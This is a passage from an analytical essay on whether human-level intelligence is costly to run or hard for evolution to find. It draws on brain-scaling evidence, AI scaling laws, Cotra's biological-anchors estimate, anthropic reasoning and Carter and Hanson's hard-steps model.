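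Shulman used the correlation to estimate how much doubling brain size would raise ability. The standard deviation of human brain size is about 10%, so he treated a doubling as roughly eight standard deviations. Multiplying by the correlation of 0.25 gives a gain of two standard deviations in ability, or 30 IQ points, enough to take an average person into about the top 2%. The larger brain would use extra energy equal to 20% of the body's present use. He doubted that this was worthwhile for most of human history, when people often died of infection or famine and could have used the energy to survive them.

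The estimate extrapolates a correlation among normal human brains to a brain outside the human range. It also measures ability by rank among people, which has no obvious equivalent in chimpanzees. Variation within a species may reflect how well each brain is built more than how much computation it can do. Shulman noted that every generation acquires new harmful mutations, some of which impair the brain. Yudkowsky makes the related point that the mathematician John von Neumann produced far more than twice the scientific output of an average person, although his brain was presumably nowhere near twice the size.

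Neuron counts vary even more than brain size. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies of the human cortex that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, with differences between individuals of 100% or more in each study. Some of that spread must be measurement error. But if even half of it is real, two people's neuron counts can differ by much of the average gap between humans and gorillas without any comparable difference in what those two people can learn.

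### Changes in organization

A brain's wiring determines what its neurons can do together. Barron (2023), in *All animal intelligence was shaped by just five leaps in brain evolution*, argues that five changes in the flow of information opened up new kinds of intelligence:

1. A diffuse network of nerves, as in jellyfish, allowed a body of many cells to move as one.
2. A central brain, as in worms and leeches, combined information from different senses and turned it into action.
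3. Feedback, as in insects, returned the output of a process to that process. Barron credits it with the ability of bees to recognize abstract concepts.
4. Several feedback systems, each connected to the others, allowed fish, reptiles, birds and dogs to use the same information in many ways at once.
5. "Reflection" allowed a brain to change its own flow of information to suit the task. Barron's example is the human brain.

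If he is right, each type of organization has its own curve *C*(*I*). Adding neurons moves an animal along its curve, and changing its organization moves it to another curve. A jellyfish with a billion extra neurons in the same diffuse network would presumably still be bad at combining what it senses.

Barron denies that the five changes form a ladder with humans at the top. A bee can learn to find its way for kilometres around its hive in less than 20 minutes of flying, while a human baby takes about a year to learn to walk. This is a problem for any single scale *I*, since a bee is better than a person at some kinds of learning and much worse at others. The last change matters most for human intelligence but is the least certain. Because humans are the only example, nobody can tell whether reflection needed a new kind of wiring or appears in any primate brain that grows large enough.

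### What the growth of hominin brains implies

Yudkowsky imagines a brain that has stopped growing, and a mutation that then lets it do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking would add little, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy to other organs, just as a household that already has enough light will spend less after buying efficient bulbs. The fossil record shows that hominin brains grew instead. Economists call the equivalent the *Jevons paradox*, in which people sometimes buy so much more light when it becomes more efficient that they spend more in total. Yudkowsky infers from the growth of hominin brains that larger brains brought substantially better thinking, that better thinking brought substantially more descendants, and that improvements in the brain's design had made extra tissue more valuable.

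Yudkowsky concludes that a better design and a brain about four times the size of a chimpanzee's (Shulman's figure is a little over three times) were enough to produce *Homo sapiens*. A hundredfold increase was not necessary, which counts against the view that each modest gain in ability requires an enormous increase in computation. He concedes that this is very weak evidence of what larger brains would have achieved with the old design. He thinks most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in the design.

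His second argument is based on the pace of evolution. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to become *Homo sapiens* as *Australopithecus* had taken to become *Homo erectus*, as one might expect if each step were much harder than the last. The benefit of each improvement cannot have become tiny either, or the brain's evolution would have almost stopped. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the whole population, which is one in 50 for an advantage of 1% and one in 5,000 for an advantage of 0.01%.

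The weak point is that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time. As hominins did more with their brains, they increasingly competed on intelligence, so a million years late in hominin evolution may contain far more selection for it than a million years early on. Steady progress per year could then hide falling progress per unit of selection. Yudkowsky accepts that selection probably increased, but replies that each mutation must still have been beneficial enough to spread. This guarantees only that the improvements added fitness. As he acknowledges, a tiny advantage in ability could have brought a large advantage in offspring if, for instance, people preferred the cleverest available mate.

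Culture changed too. Humans went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but this can't measure what a larger brain did for one person, because the achievement took millions of people sharing knowledge. Yudkowsky argues that larger brains and culture were both necessary, since chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much of the human advantage came from each.

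His first argument also leaves out the food supply. If food became easier to get, brains could have grown even if an extra neuron was no more useful than before.

Selection may not have favoured large brains at all. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles present a mathematical model which, like the one in the previous section, links brain growth to skill in getting food. In their model, human-sized brains evolve as a by-product of selection for more ovarian follicles, the structures in which eggs develop. If that is what happened, brain growth would not be direct evidence that better thinking raised fitness. This threatens Yudkowsky's argument less than it seems to, because brain growth in the model still depends on how much learning improves the animal's ability to get food. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles have not yet compared their model with rival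 models, and it makes the brains of Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* grow much faster than the fossils indicate.

### Brains and machine learning

Shulman gives brain size more credit for human intelligence than Yudkowsky does. Herculano-Houzel has described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with roughly the number of neurons expected in a primate brain of its size. Humans have larger brains and longer childhoods than chimpanzees, which Shulman compares to building a larger AI model and training it for longer. AI systems have kept improving as developers increased model size and training time, and have gained abilities that sceptics said were out of reach. He therefore thinks much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees could have come from more computation of the same kind.

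Yudkowsky agrees that the human brain looks much like an enlarged chimpanzee brain, but explains this differently. A complicated new organ needs many mutations that depend on one another, and each must become common before selection can favour the next. A few hundred thousand generations was enough time for many small adjustments to the old design, but too little for a new one. Those adjustments might account for most of the difference in ability, and brain anatomy alone can't show whether they do.

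By the standards of AI training, animals also learn for an oddly short time given the size of their brains. The *Chinchilla* study by the AI company DeepMind worked out how to divide a fixed amount of training computation between the size of a model and the amount of data. Shulman said that applying its rule to a brain of human size would mean many millions of years of education. A developer can keep training a machine at a cost that rises almost in proportion to the time, and so get gains that evolution could not, because no animal would survive so long a childhood.

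Machine learning has the great advantage that researchers can change the amount of computation and measure the result. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and their *loss* measures how bad their predictions are. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss falls as a power of the computation used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05. Tripling the computation cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times as much computation. Developers have since begun to use large amounts of computation for training by trial and error and for longer reasoning before an answer, but this curve doesn't cover either use.

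That is an extremely steep gradient when measured by loss, but it looks much gentler when measured by what the models can do, because small reductions in loss have come with large gains in usefulness. Neither scale measures an animal's fitness. Loss averages over every word, important or not, while an animal's survival may depend on a handful of decisions, such as where to look for water in a drought. An animal must also find food for the extra neurons, and it may have no hands to carry out a better idea. The scaling law shows that returns to computation can be smooth and predictable over a huge range. This makes a slow climb in brains more plausible, but the law's exponent can't be applied to brains.

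### Why small gains can matter

Even if each gain in ability takes exponentially more computation, the gains may still be worth having. Branwen defends this claim in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, which argues against the view that AI can never be much more powerful than people because many important problems get exponentially harder as they get larger. He accepts that adding neurons brings diminishing returns. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem 11 times as clever, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. These are impressions of cleverness, which has no defined scale here, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

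He argues that exponential difficulty usually applies to perfect solutions in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a famous example, yet programmers have found a route through 1.9 million cities that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. An animal likewise needs only a good enough route to food.

Branwen also argues that competition magnifies small advantages. A horse that runs slightly faster than the rest wins the whole prize. He calculates that a chess program able to win 94% of its games against the best human player would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages also accumulate in any task with many steps. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 82% of the time. A smooth improvement in ability can therefore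 look like a threshold to anyone who sees only whether the tool was made.

Natural selection compounds advantages in the same way. If one type of animal leaves 1% more descendants than another in every generation, its numbers relative to the other grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 generations. The 1% must be a net gain, after subtracting any descendants lost because of the larger brain's demands. This is a stricter test than Branwen's AI systems face, since their owners can buy more computers. But an animal that passes it will spread even if the extra neurons add very little ability. A steep computation gradient can therefore coexist with a high return in fitness if the animal's way of life makes a slight advantage in thinking decisive.

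## How much searching evolution had to do

Natural selection can favour a better brain only after mutation has produced one, so evolution has to find a working design before the energy needed to run it matters. A design can be hard to find but easy to run, much as a ten-digit code takes seconds to type, but a thief guessing at random would need about ten billion attempts on average. Large bodies are the reverse case, since species have evolved them many times through small changes in growth, yet every extra kilogram needs feeding for life. What we should expect of intelligence depends on whether it is hard to find, hard to fuel, or both.

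| Running cost | Search cost | When intelligence should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Soon after the first nervous systems, in many lineages |
| High | Low | Once some lineage can feed the brain and benefit from it, and probably more than once |
| Low | High | At an unpredictable time, if ever, with little connection to diet or body size |
| High | High | Only if a lucky find happens in a lineage that can afford it |

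Animals had nervous systems for some 600 million years before one species built a steam engine, which is hard to reconcile with the first row. The idea that intelligence is rare because computation is expensive belongs in the second row. It requires evolution's search to have been easy enough that brains were limited by a shortage of food, or of uses for them, rather than by the wait for the right mutation.

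One brain may also contain parts of both kinds. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a hypothetical brain in which an "easy" module, which ordinary selection can improve, works with a "hard" module that appears by luck. Before the hard module appears, a rough substitute does its job badly. If selection kept enlarging the easy module after the hard module appeared, fossil skulls would show steadily growing brains and no sign of the lucky step. A smooth rise in brain size therefore can't establish that the search was easy.

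### Adding up the computation in every brain

The best-known estimate of how much searching evolution did comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when developers could afford to train an AI system that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared that task with several biological processes and gave evolution only 10% of the weight. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, a date that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says "no longer seems plausible". Her estimate of evolution's search doesn't depend on that forecast.

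Cotra measures nervous activity in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The question is how many of these steps a computer would need to imitate every nervous system that has ever existed. Her estimate multiplies three factors:

- *Time.* Nervous systems are about 600 million years old, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds to 10^16.
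- *Animals.* She takes the typical animal to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, with about 10^21 alive at any moment.
- *Computation per animal.* She assumes 10,000 FLOP per second. The best-studied nematode, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses.

The product is 10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

Nematodes account for most of the total because there are so many of them. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, and at that rate the billions of people alive today perform nearly as much computation as all the nematodes. But the human population became this large only very recently. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, put it at under ten million before farming, and at Cotra's rate those people's brains would have done only about a thousandth as much computation as the nematodes.

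By the same figures, running a human brain for 32 years takes about 10^24 FLOP. Evolution's search took 10^17 times as much, based on Cotra's estimate of the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution.

The total is the product of the three factors, so a tenfold change in any one of them changes the total tenfold, but such a change is more believable for some factors than for others.

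| Change | What it would mean | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cotra's estimate | 10^41 |
| A tenth of the time | Counting only the last 60 million years | 10^40 |
| Ten times the time | Six billion years, longer than Earth has existed | 10^42 |
| A tenth of the animals | The low end of estimates for nematodes today | 10^40 |
| Ten times the animals | The high end of those estimates | 10^42 |
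| A tenth of the computation per animal | About one operation per synapse every seven or eight seconds | 10^40 |
| Ten times the computation per animal | About 13 operations per synapse every second | 10^42 |
| All three ten times smaller | | 10^38 |
| All three ten times larger | | 10^44 |

The computation per animal is the least certain factor, because it depends on how much of a neuron's detail one has to imitate. Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation eight years earlier. They multiplied 10^19 insects by the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, then added a factor of ten for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at a time. The simplest models they consider need roughly one FLOP per second for each neuron, and the most detailed need about ten billion. Over a billion years, those inputs give a total between 3 × 10^41 and 4 × 10^51 FLOP, and the entire spread comes from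 the choice of neuron model. The range printed in their paper starts about a thousand times lower.

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes an energy-based estimate by Ege Erdil, who started from the 4 × 10^24 joules that Earth receives from the Sun each year and the minimum energy physically needed to erase one bit of information. After rough allowances for how far real systems fall short of that minimum, and for the sunlight that plays no part in evolution, Erdil arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the efficiency of the human body, which lowered the estimate to 2 × 10^40 FLOP.

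They regard this as an upper bound, although it is a fifth of Cotra's central estimate, which is a small difference given how uncertain the inputs are. The bound also assumes that the average living thing gets no more computation from its energy than a human does. Some animals might get more, since pigeon neurons use a third as much glucose as mammalian neurons.

### Does only brain activity count?

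*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* objects that neurons have no special place in evolution. A brain's computation can improve that brain during one lifetime, but natural selection changes DNA and acts on the whole animal, so a heart, a gut or a drought can affect the result as much as a neuron can. Embryonic development matters too, because genes have to build a brain before it can do anything.

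The essay therefore counts atoms, allowing one operation per second for each of the 10^28 atoms in a person. It multiplies this by 10^10 people, and by a million to cover other life and the environment. Over 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^60 FLOP. The essay gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a slip. Even the corrected figure is 10^19 times Cotra's, but one operation per atom per second and the factor of a million are little more than guesses.

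A cruder environment would add far less. Ahuja and Schmidt use examples from Nuño Sempere, who raised the same concern, to calculate that running a world as simple as the video game *Minecraft* for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a negligible addition to 10^41. But one such world could hardly provide an environment for 10^21 worms. The total would double if each worm's surroundings took as much computation as its nervous system, and would rise to about 10^47 if they took a million times as much.

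The usual reply is that most of evolution's activity was not a search for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point to the contest between immune systems and parasites, and to mutations that kill their carriers every time they occur. They think an engineer could avoid much of this waste, which might cut the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A cut of 25 can't apply to Cotra's total, since it would leave 10^16 FLOP, or ten seconds of work by one human brain. It makes sense only if the true total is near the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range.

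The objection and the reply both matter more for repeating evolution on a computer than for explaining why intelligence is rare. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish what evolution did from what people would need to do to simulate it. A living planet has weather, bodies and embryos that nobody has to compute, and it also has parasites and lethal mutations. If other living planets are similar in these respects, counting such things raises the amount of search a planet needs and the amount it supplies by about the same factor. The ratio between the two, which determines how rare intelligence is, therefore stays about the same.

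The total also makes no distinction between animals on very different branches of the family tree. Shulman and Bostrom note that the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, was also an ancestor of nematodes. Almost all the nematodes in Cotra's sum therefore lived after their line had separated from ours. They count as failed attempts at evolving intelligence, but selection among them did not shape the human brain.

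A commenter in the discussion of *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* rejects the total because it doesn't account for the success of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. By 2022 the largest AI models had used around 10^24 FLOP in training, a factor of 10^17 below Cotra's figure of 10^41. This is good evidence that designing a capable system needn't take anything close to Cotra's figure. It is much weaker evidence about natural selection, since these models learned from text that people had already written and were designed by engineers.

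The amount of nervous activity may be the wrong thing to measure. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, so the number of possible genomes of that length has about 1.8 billion digits, far too many for a human to be found on any planet by trying genomes at random. Evolution succeeded because it could keep small improvements and build on them, so how much searching it needed depends mainly on whether such improvements lead all the way to human-level intelligence. If they do, the search might need far less than 10^41 FLOP of nervous activity, but if there is one large gap along the way, it might need far more than any planet can supply.

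### Searches that usually fail

Any estimate of how much searching evolution did on Earth comes from a planet where the search produced intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life produce them. In Hard Intelligence, there is no such path, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligent beings, by luck. In either case, every civilization will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet.

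*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* applies this selection effect to the evolutionary total. If evolution runs on many planets and produces general intelligence on only a few, the computation on one of the successful planets may greatly understate how hard general intelligence is to produce.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose that every unit of search has the same small chance of success, regardless of what came before, as when the thief guesses codes at random. Let *N* be the average amount of search needed and *S* the amount that a planet supplies while it remains habitable. The chance that the planet succeeds is

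*P* = 1 − e^(−*S*/*N*)

Now suppose every planet supplies 10^41 FLOP of search, but success takes 10^44 FLOP on average. Each planet supplies a thousandth of that average, so its chance of success is *P* = 1 − e^(−0.001) ≈ 0.09995%, or about one in a thousand.

| Search supplied, as a share of the average needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 99.995% |
| Equal | 63% |
| One tenth | 9.5% |
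| One thousandth | 0.1% |
| One millionth | 0.0001% |

On the one planet in a thousand that gets lucky, someone repeating Cotra's estimate would add up the computation of all the local worms and get at most 10^41. If she concluded that about this much search is normally enough, she would be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. She couldn't discover the mistake by measuring her own planet's search more carefully, because when success is this unlikely, it is almost equally likely to come at any point in the available search. Successful planets will therefore have used about half of their available search on average, whether the average needed is 10^44 or 10^60.

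Ahuja and Schmidt recommend Mark Xu's later summary of Shulman and Bostrom's paper, which explains this with two locks. One takes anywhere from 0 to 20 seconds to pick, and the other anywhere from 0 to 1,000, with every time in the range equally likely. If you hear only about the occasions when someone picked both locks in under 20 seconds each, the times for the two locks have the same distribution, even though the second lock opens that quickly only 2% of the time. Xu concludes that an evolutionary step that normally takes a billion years and one that normally takes a hundred billion can leave the same record on a planet where both happened.

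Improvements to a brain often build on one another, unlike the thief's guesses. If reaching intelligence takes a fixed 10^44 FLOP of accumulated improvement, a planet that supplies only a thousandth of this will never produce intelligence, and neither will any of a thousand such planets. Observers could then live only on planets that supply enough, and their own planet's total would be a fair guide to what the search requires, even if that planet were unusually rich in life.

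The size of the correction therefore depends on how much the search relies on luck. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil tried to estimate it using a model by Hanson in which one expanding civilization arises for every 10^20 planets. If the search were pure guessing, Earth's total would have to be multiplied by roughly 10^20. But Erdil also considered John Schulman's (not Carl Shulman's) point that many separate short computations are much less useful than a single long one, and arrived at a factor of at most a million, which would raise Cotra's figure to at most 10^47. This reduction is reasonable only to the extent that the search accumulates improvements, and the 10^20 depends on Hanson's model.

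Erdil also suggested that no correction may be needed, because the abilities that matter most for general intelligence developed within the last ten million years. That is much shorter than the roughly 300 million years between lucky steps in Hanson's model. The argument works only if those recent abilities were the hard part of evolving intelligence. A much earlier lucky event, such as the origin of neurons, could still have made everything afterwards possible.

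### Does our existence count as evidence?

So far, it seems we can't infer from human existence whether the search was easy. Whether that is right depends on a disputed question in *anthropic reasoning*, the study of what observers can infer from their own existence. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules for making such inferences.

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you had been picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, such as all humans or all evolved intelligent beings. Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), your existence is also evidence that many observers exist, because a world with more of them had more chances to include you.

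They illustrate this with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely under SSA, because everyone in either world would be in your position. Under SIA, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Suppose you then learn you are in one of the first ten rooms. Everyone would be in those rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails, so under SSA heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under SIA, this evidence exactly cancels the original advantage of tails, and the odds become equal.

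The same rules give very different answers about evolution. Suppose there are a million living planets, and two theories seem equally likely before we take our own existence into account. Each planet supplies ten times the average search needed under the easy theory, and one thousandth of that average under the hard theory.

| | Easy search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that produce observers | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000 |
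| Share of observers who find that their planet succeeded | 100% | 100% |
| Odds under SSA | 1 | 1 |
| Odds under SIA | 1,000 | 1 |

Under SSA, the second row of figures determines the update. It is the same for both theories, so the odds don't change. Under SIA, the first row determines the update, and the odds shift towards the easy theory by a factor of a thousand, assuming that each successful planet has about the same number of observers in our position. If intelligence appears on one planet in 10^1000, as in Hard Intelligence, the factor becomes about 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom remark that a believer in SIA should then ignore even biological evidence that made the hard theory a trillion trillion times as likely.

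This would settle a question about biology remarkably easily. SIA also has a consequence that many people find absurd: anyone who thinks there is any chance of a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. Shulman and Bostrom don't consider this a refutation, since some defenders of SIA accept it.

SIA tends to favour theories in which intelligence evolves fairly reliably but something stops civilizations from spreading. It doesn't favour the easiest possible search, because if intelligence evolved very quickly, few civilizations would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth. And if intelligence were common, someone might have settled the galaxy before humans appeared. But if a few advanced civilizations could simulate enormous numbers of people like us, making intelligence more common would hardly increase the number of such observers. Xu points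 out that SIA then can't strongly distinguish between a search that succeeds in every solar system and one that succeeds only a few times per galaxy. It would still count heavily against a search that succeeds on one in 10^1000 planets.

SSA also has a weakness, because its answers can depend on which observers the group includes. In the coin toss, if the group contains only people who know they are in the first ten rooms, the discovery no longer favours heads. SIA avoids this problem as long as the group includes everyone whose situation is indistinguishable from yours. Philosophers have not agreed on either rule, so a confident claim that human existence shows the search was easy depends on a disputed assumption.

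Under SSA, evidence about how easily something evolves has to come from events that observers need not find in their own past. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Observers could exist on a planet where echolocation never evolved, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it evolves easily on planets like ours. The same reasoning applies to mental abilities that evolved several times, including outside the human line. The dates of the major evolutionary steps can also help, because a search that depends on luck may spread its successes over a planet's history differently from one that accumulates improvements.

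## What a slow climb, a hard step and a late-opening environment each predict

A slow climb, a hard step and a late-opening environment can all make intelligence appear late in a planet's history, so we can't distinguish them by lateness alone. The spacing of earlier events, repeated origins and the progress of other lineages are more informative.

### A slow climb

Suppose the largest brain on a planet starts with *N*₀ neurons and grows exponentially at a rate *g*. If human-level intelligence needs *R* neurons, it arrives after a time

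*t* = ln(*R*/*N*₀) / *g*

If the number of neurons doubled every 30 million years, a pace chosen only for illustration, growing from the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly to the 86 billion of a human would take just under 20 doublings, or about 590 million years. That is roughly how long nervous systems have existed, though the match is partly luck. Starting from a few hundred neurons, as in a nematode, would add about 250 million years.

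Suppose that human-level intelligence needed ten times as many neurons. The extra wait would be ln(10)/*g* regardless of the starting point, or about 100 million years at this pace. Hominin brains grew much faster, roughly tripling in three million years. At that pace, the extra wait would be only about six million years, and a thousandfold higher requirement would add only 19 million. A steep computation gradient therefore explains lateness only if brains grew slowly.

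The energy that computation uses can also slow brain growth itself. If each added neuron brings little benefit, or food is scarce, selection enlarges brains more slowly and *g* falls. A lower *g* delays intelligence much more than a higher requirement does, because *R* is inside the logarithm and *g* is not. Halving *g* in the example adds 590 million years, about six times the delay from a tenfold higher requirement. The claim that intelligence came late because computation uses so much energy is therefore mostly a claim about how slowly brains grew.

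The length of a slow climb is also fairly predictable. If the climb consists of *k* easy steps with equal average waits, luck typically changes its length by about 1/√*k* of the average. With 100 steps, that is 10%, or about 60 million years in a climb of 600 million. Similar planets should then reach human-level intelligence at similar ages, and on any one planet the next most intelligent lineages should be close behind the first. At one doubling per 30 million years, a lineage with a quarter of the leader's neurons is two doublings, or 60 million years, behind.

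Unlike a slow climb, hard steps explain why the whole process should take about as long as the planet stays habitable.

### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

*Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) calculates when hard steps should happen on planets where all of them succeed.

Suppose intelligence needs *n* hard steps, in a fixed order, within a habitable window of length *T*. Step *i* happens at a constant rate λᵢ, so its average wait is 1/λᵢ, which is much longer than *T*. The chance that it happens in any particular million years is tiny and hardly changes during the window, because the step has almost certainly not happened yet. Every set of dates in the right order is therefore about equally likely. The room for fitting *n* ordered dates into a time *t* is *t*ⁿ/*n*!, so the chance of completing all the steps by then is

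*P*(*t*) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × *t*ⁿ/*n*!

Now consider only the planets that finish before their window closes. Dividing *P*(*t*) by *P*(*T*) gives the share of them that have finished by time *t*:

(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

The rates have cancelled out. The chance of finishing at a particular moment is proportional to the slope of this curve, *nt*ⁿ⁻¹/*T*ⁿ, which rises throughout the window if there is more than one step. The average finishing time is *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the window, which is halfway with one step and 83% of the way with five.

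By the same reasoning, step number *r* happens on average *r*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the window. With five steps, the average dates divide the window into six equal parts, and the last part is the time remaining after intelligence appears. Making one step a hundred times harder makes success a hundred times rarer, but it doesn't change when the step happens on the planets that succeed.

Hanson uses a longer version of the lock-picking example, in which a burglar has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In the rare cases where the burglar opens all five in time, the two easiest locks take roughly their usual time, the third takes about 12 minutes, and the fourth and fifth take about 14 minutes each. About 14 minutes are left at the end.

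In *New Hard Steps Results*, Hanson describes work by the statistician David Aldous, who found that hard steps still take similar times if each one's chance of success starts near zero and rises steadily instead of staying constant. Aldous also extended the result to histories with many possible branches.

The steps are evenly spaced only on average, however. On a single planet, they occur at random times within the window. With five steps, the longest of the six intervals covers 41% of the window on average, and the shortest covers less than 3%.

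How surprising is a very short interval? For a particular interval to last longer than *d*, all *n* steps have to fit into what is left of the window once a stretch of length *d* is taken out. The chance of that is (1 − *d*/*T*)ⁿ, so the chance that the interval is as short as *d* is

1 − (1 − *d*/*T*)ⁿ

With five steps and a window of five billion years, the results are as follows.

| Length of interval | Chance that one chosen interval is this short | Chance that at least one of the six is |
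|---|---|---|
| 500 million years | 41% | 99% |
| 100 million years | 10% | 47% |
| 10 million years | 1% | 6% |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The last column applies when someone picks the shortest interval after looking through the whole record. Either way, an interval of a few million years, such as the last stretch from ape to human, would be surprising if it contained an ordinary hard step.

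### Opportunities that close early

These formulas assume that a step can happen at any time until the planet becomes uninhabitable. Suppose instead that a step is possible only within a window of length *w* after the previous step, and *w* is much shorter than *T*. Where the step succeeds, it is about equally likely to happen at any moment in that window, so it takes *w*/2 on average, however hard it is.

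For example, if the opportunity lasts two million years, the step will seem to have taken about a million, even if it would take a trillion years on average with no time limit. Only one planet in 500,000 would complete the step in time, and any observers there would see a quick step. A quick step is therefore evidence of an easy one only if the opportunity would have stayed open for much longer than the step took.

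Life may have had only a limited period in which it could begin. Mills and colleagues note that it began without oxygen and probably needed an oxygen-free world, which photosynthesis later ended. But that period lasted nearly two billion years, so it does little to explain why life appeared within a few hundred million years. The conditions for intelligence to evolve might be a temporary combination of climate, diet and anatomy, which could easily last only a few million years.

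Catastrophes can also limit the time available for the next advance. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) extends Carter's model to include disasters that undo earlier progress. If a disaster is likely to wipe out one advance before the next arrives, the planets that complete both will tend to be those where the second followed quickly.

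The extreme case is what Hanson calls a *try-once* step, which succeeds or fails immediately, with no second chance. One possible example is a planet's starting mass. Try-once steps and very brief opportunities take almost no time, so a count of hard steps based on dates also misses them. If a planet passed five ordinary hard steps and ten brief ones, its history would still look like that of a planet with five.

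### How an expensive brain could create a hard step

If computation takes a lot of resources, a slow climb is the most natural prediction, but there can be a hard step if a larger brain uses those resources before it brings any benefit. Suppose that extra neurons are useless until the brain's wiring also changes, or until childhood becomes long enough to train them. Every animal with only some of these changes is then worse off than its ancestors, and selection removes it. Biologists call these disadvantageous intermediate stages a *fitness valley*. A lineage can cross it if the missing mutations happen to appear before selection has eliminated the ones already there.

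A rough calculation shows how long this could take. Imagine a population of 10,000 animals in which each necessary mutation appears once in a million births. Animals with an incomplete set leave 1% fewer offspring, and those with the complete set leave 5% more. To keep the sums simple, each animal has one copy of each gene. If two mutations are enough:

- The first mutation appears about once every 100 generations.
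- Each time, it leaves about 100 carriers in total before it dies out, so the chance that one of them produces an offspring with the second mutation is about one in 10,000.
- An animal with both mutations has about a 10% chance of founding a line that takes over the population, by the 2*s* rule that Yudkowsky used.

Multiplying these gives one success in ten million generations, or 200 million years if a generation lasts 20 years. If the brain needs three mutations, and animals with two are still 1% worse off, the wait is 10,000 times longer, or two trillion years, which makes this a very hard step rather than a slow process.

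In a valley, the more energy the brain uses, the longer the wait. If an incomplete set of mutations reduced the number of offspring by only 0.1%, each mutation would survive about ten times as long, and the three-mutation wait would fall a hundredfold, to 20 billion years. A period of plentiful food could temporarily remove the disadvantage. The step would then depend on the environment and might be possible only for a limited time.

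Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a similar possibility for language, which might depend on a specific combination of gene variants that are neutral on their own, so that selection wouldn't favour any of them until all were present. If the combination has *N* parts, each with two possible states, the rate of finding it falls as 2^(−*N*). They add that the energy a large brain uses and the parental care it requires could make language even less likely to evolve. Other researchers think selection shaped language gradually, as it shaped the eye, in which case there would be no valley.

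There is no direct evidence that human ancestors crossed a fitness valley. Their brains grew over about 2.5 million years, which suggests that intermediate-sized brains were worth having. A valley in wiring or language is harder to rule out because neither leaves fossils.

### How many hard steps do Earth's dates suggest?

*Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson 1998) uses the spacing result to devise timing tests. If several past transitions were hard, the times they took and the time left until Earth can no longer support life should all look like draws from the same distribution. A proposed list of hard steps is less plausible if one of its intervals is far shorter than the others, or if far more time remains than the spacing suggests.

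The early origin of life passes this test easily. In one set of dates that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use, Earth became habitable 4.2 billion years ago and life appeared 0.4 billion years later, within a total window of 5.2 billion years. With four hard steps, the chance of an interval that short is 27%.

We can estimate the number of hard steps, *n*, from how much longer Earth will remain habitable, because on average the remaining time should be *T*/(*n* + 1). When Carter first made the argument, he expected another five billion habitable years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Based on current climate models, about one billion years remain out of a total of six billion, which suggests about five steps. Carter considers four to eight plausible and prefers five, or six if life began on Mars. Watson's (2008) best guess is four.

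These numbers are all uncertain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an analysis in which even 12 steps fall within the 95% confidence interval, and the result depends heavily on the climate model. *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*, a post on Overcoming Bias, starts from an estimate that 1.75 to 3.25 billion years remain and concludes that there were only one or two hard steps, none of them in the last half-billion years. If that estimate is right, the growth of large brains included no ordinary hard step.

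### Working out the rates from the dates

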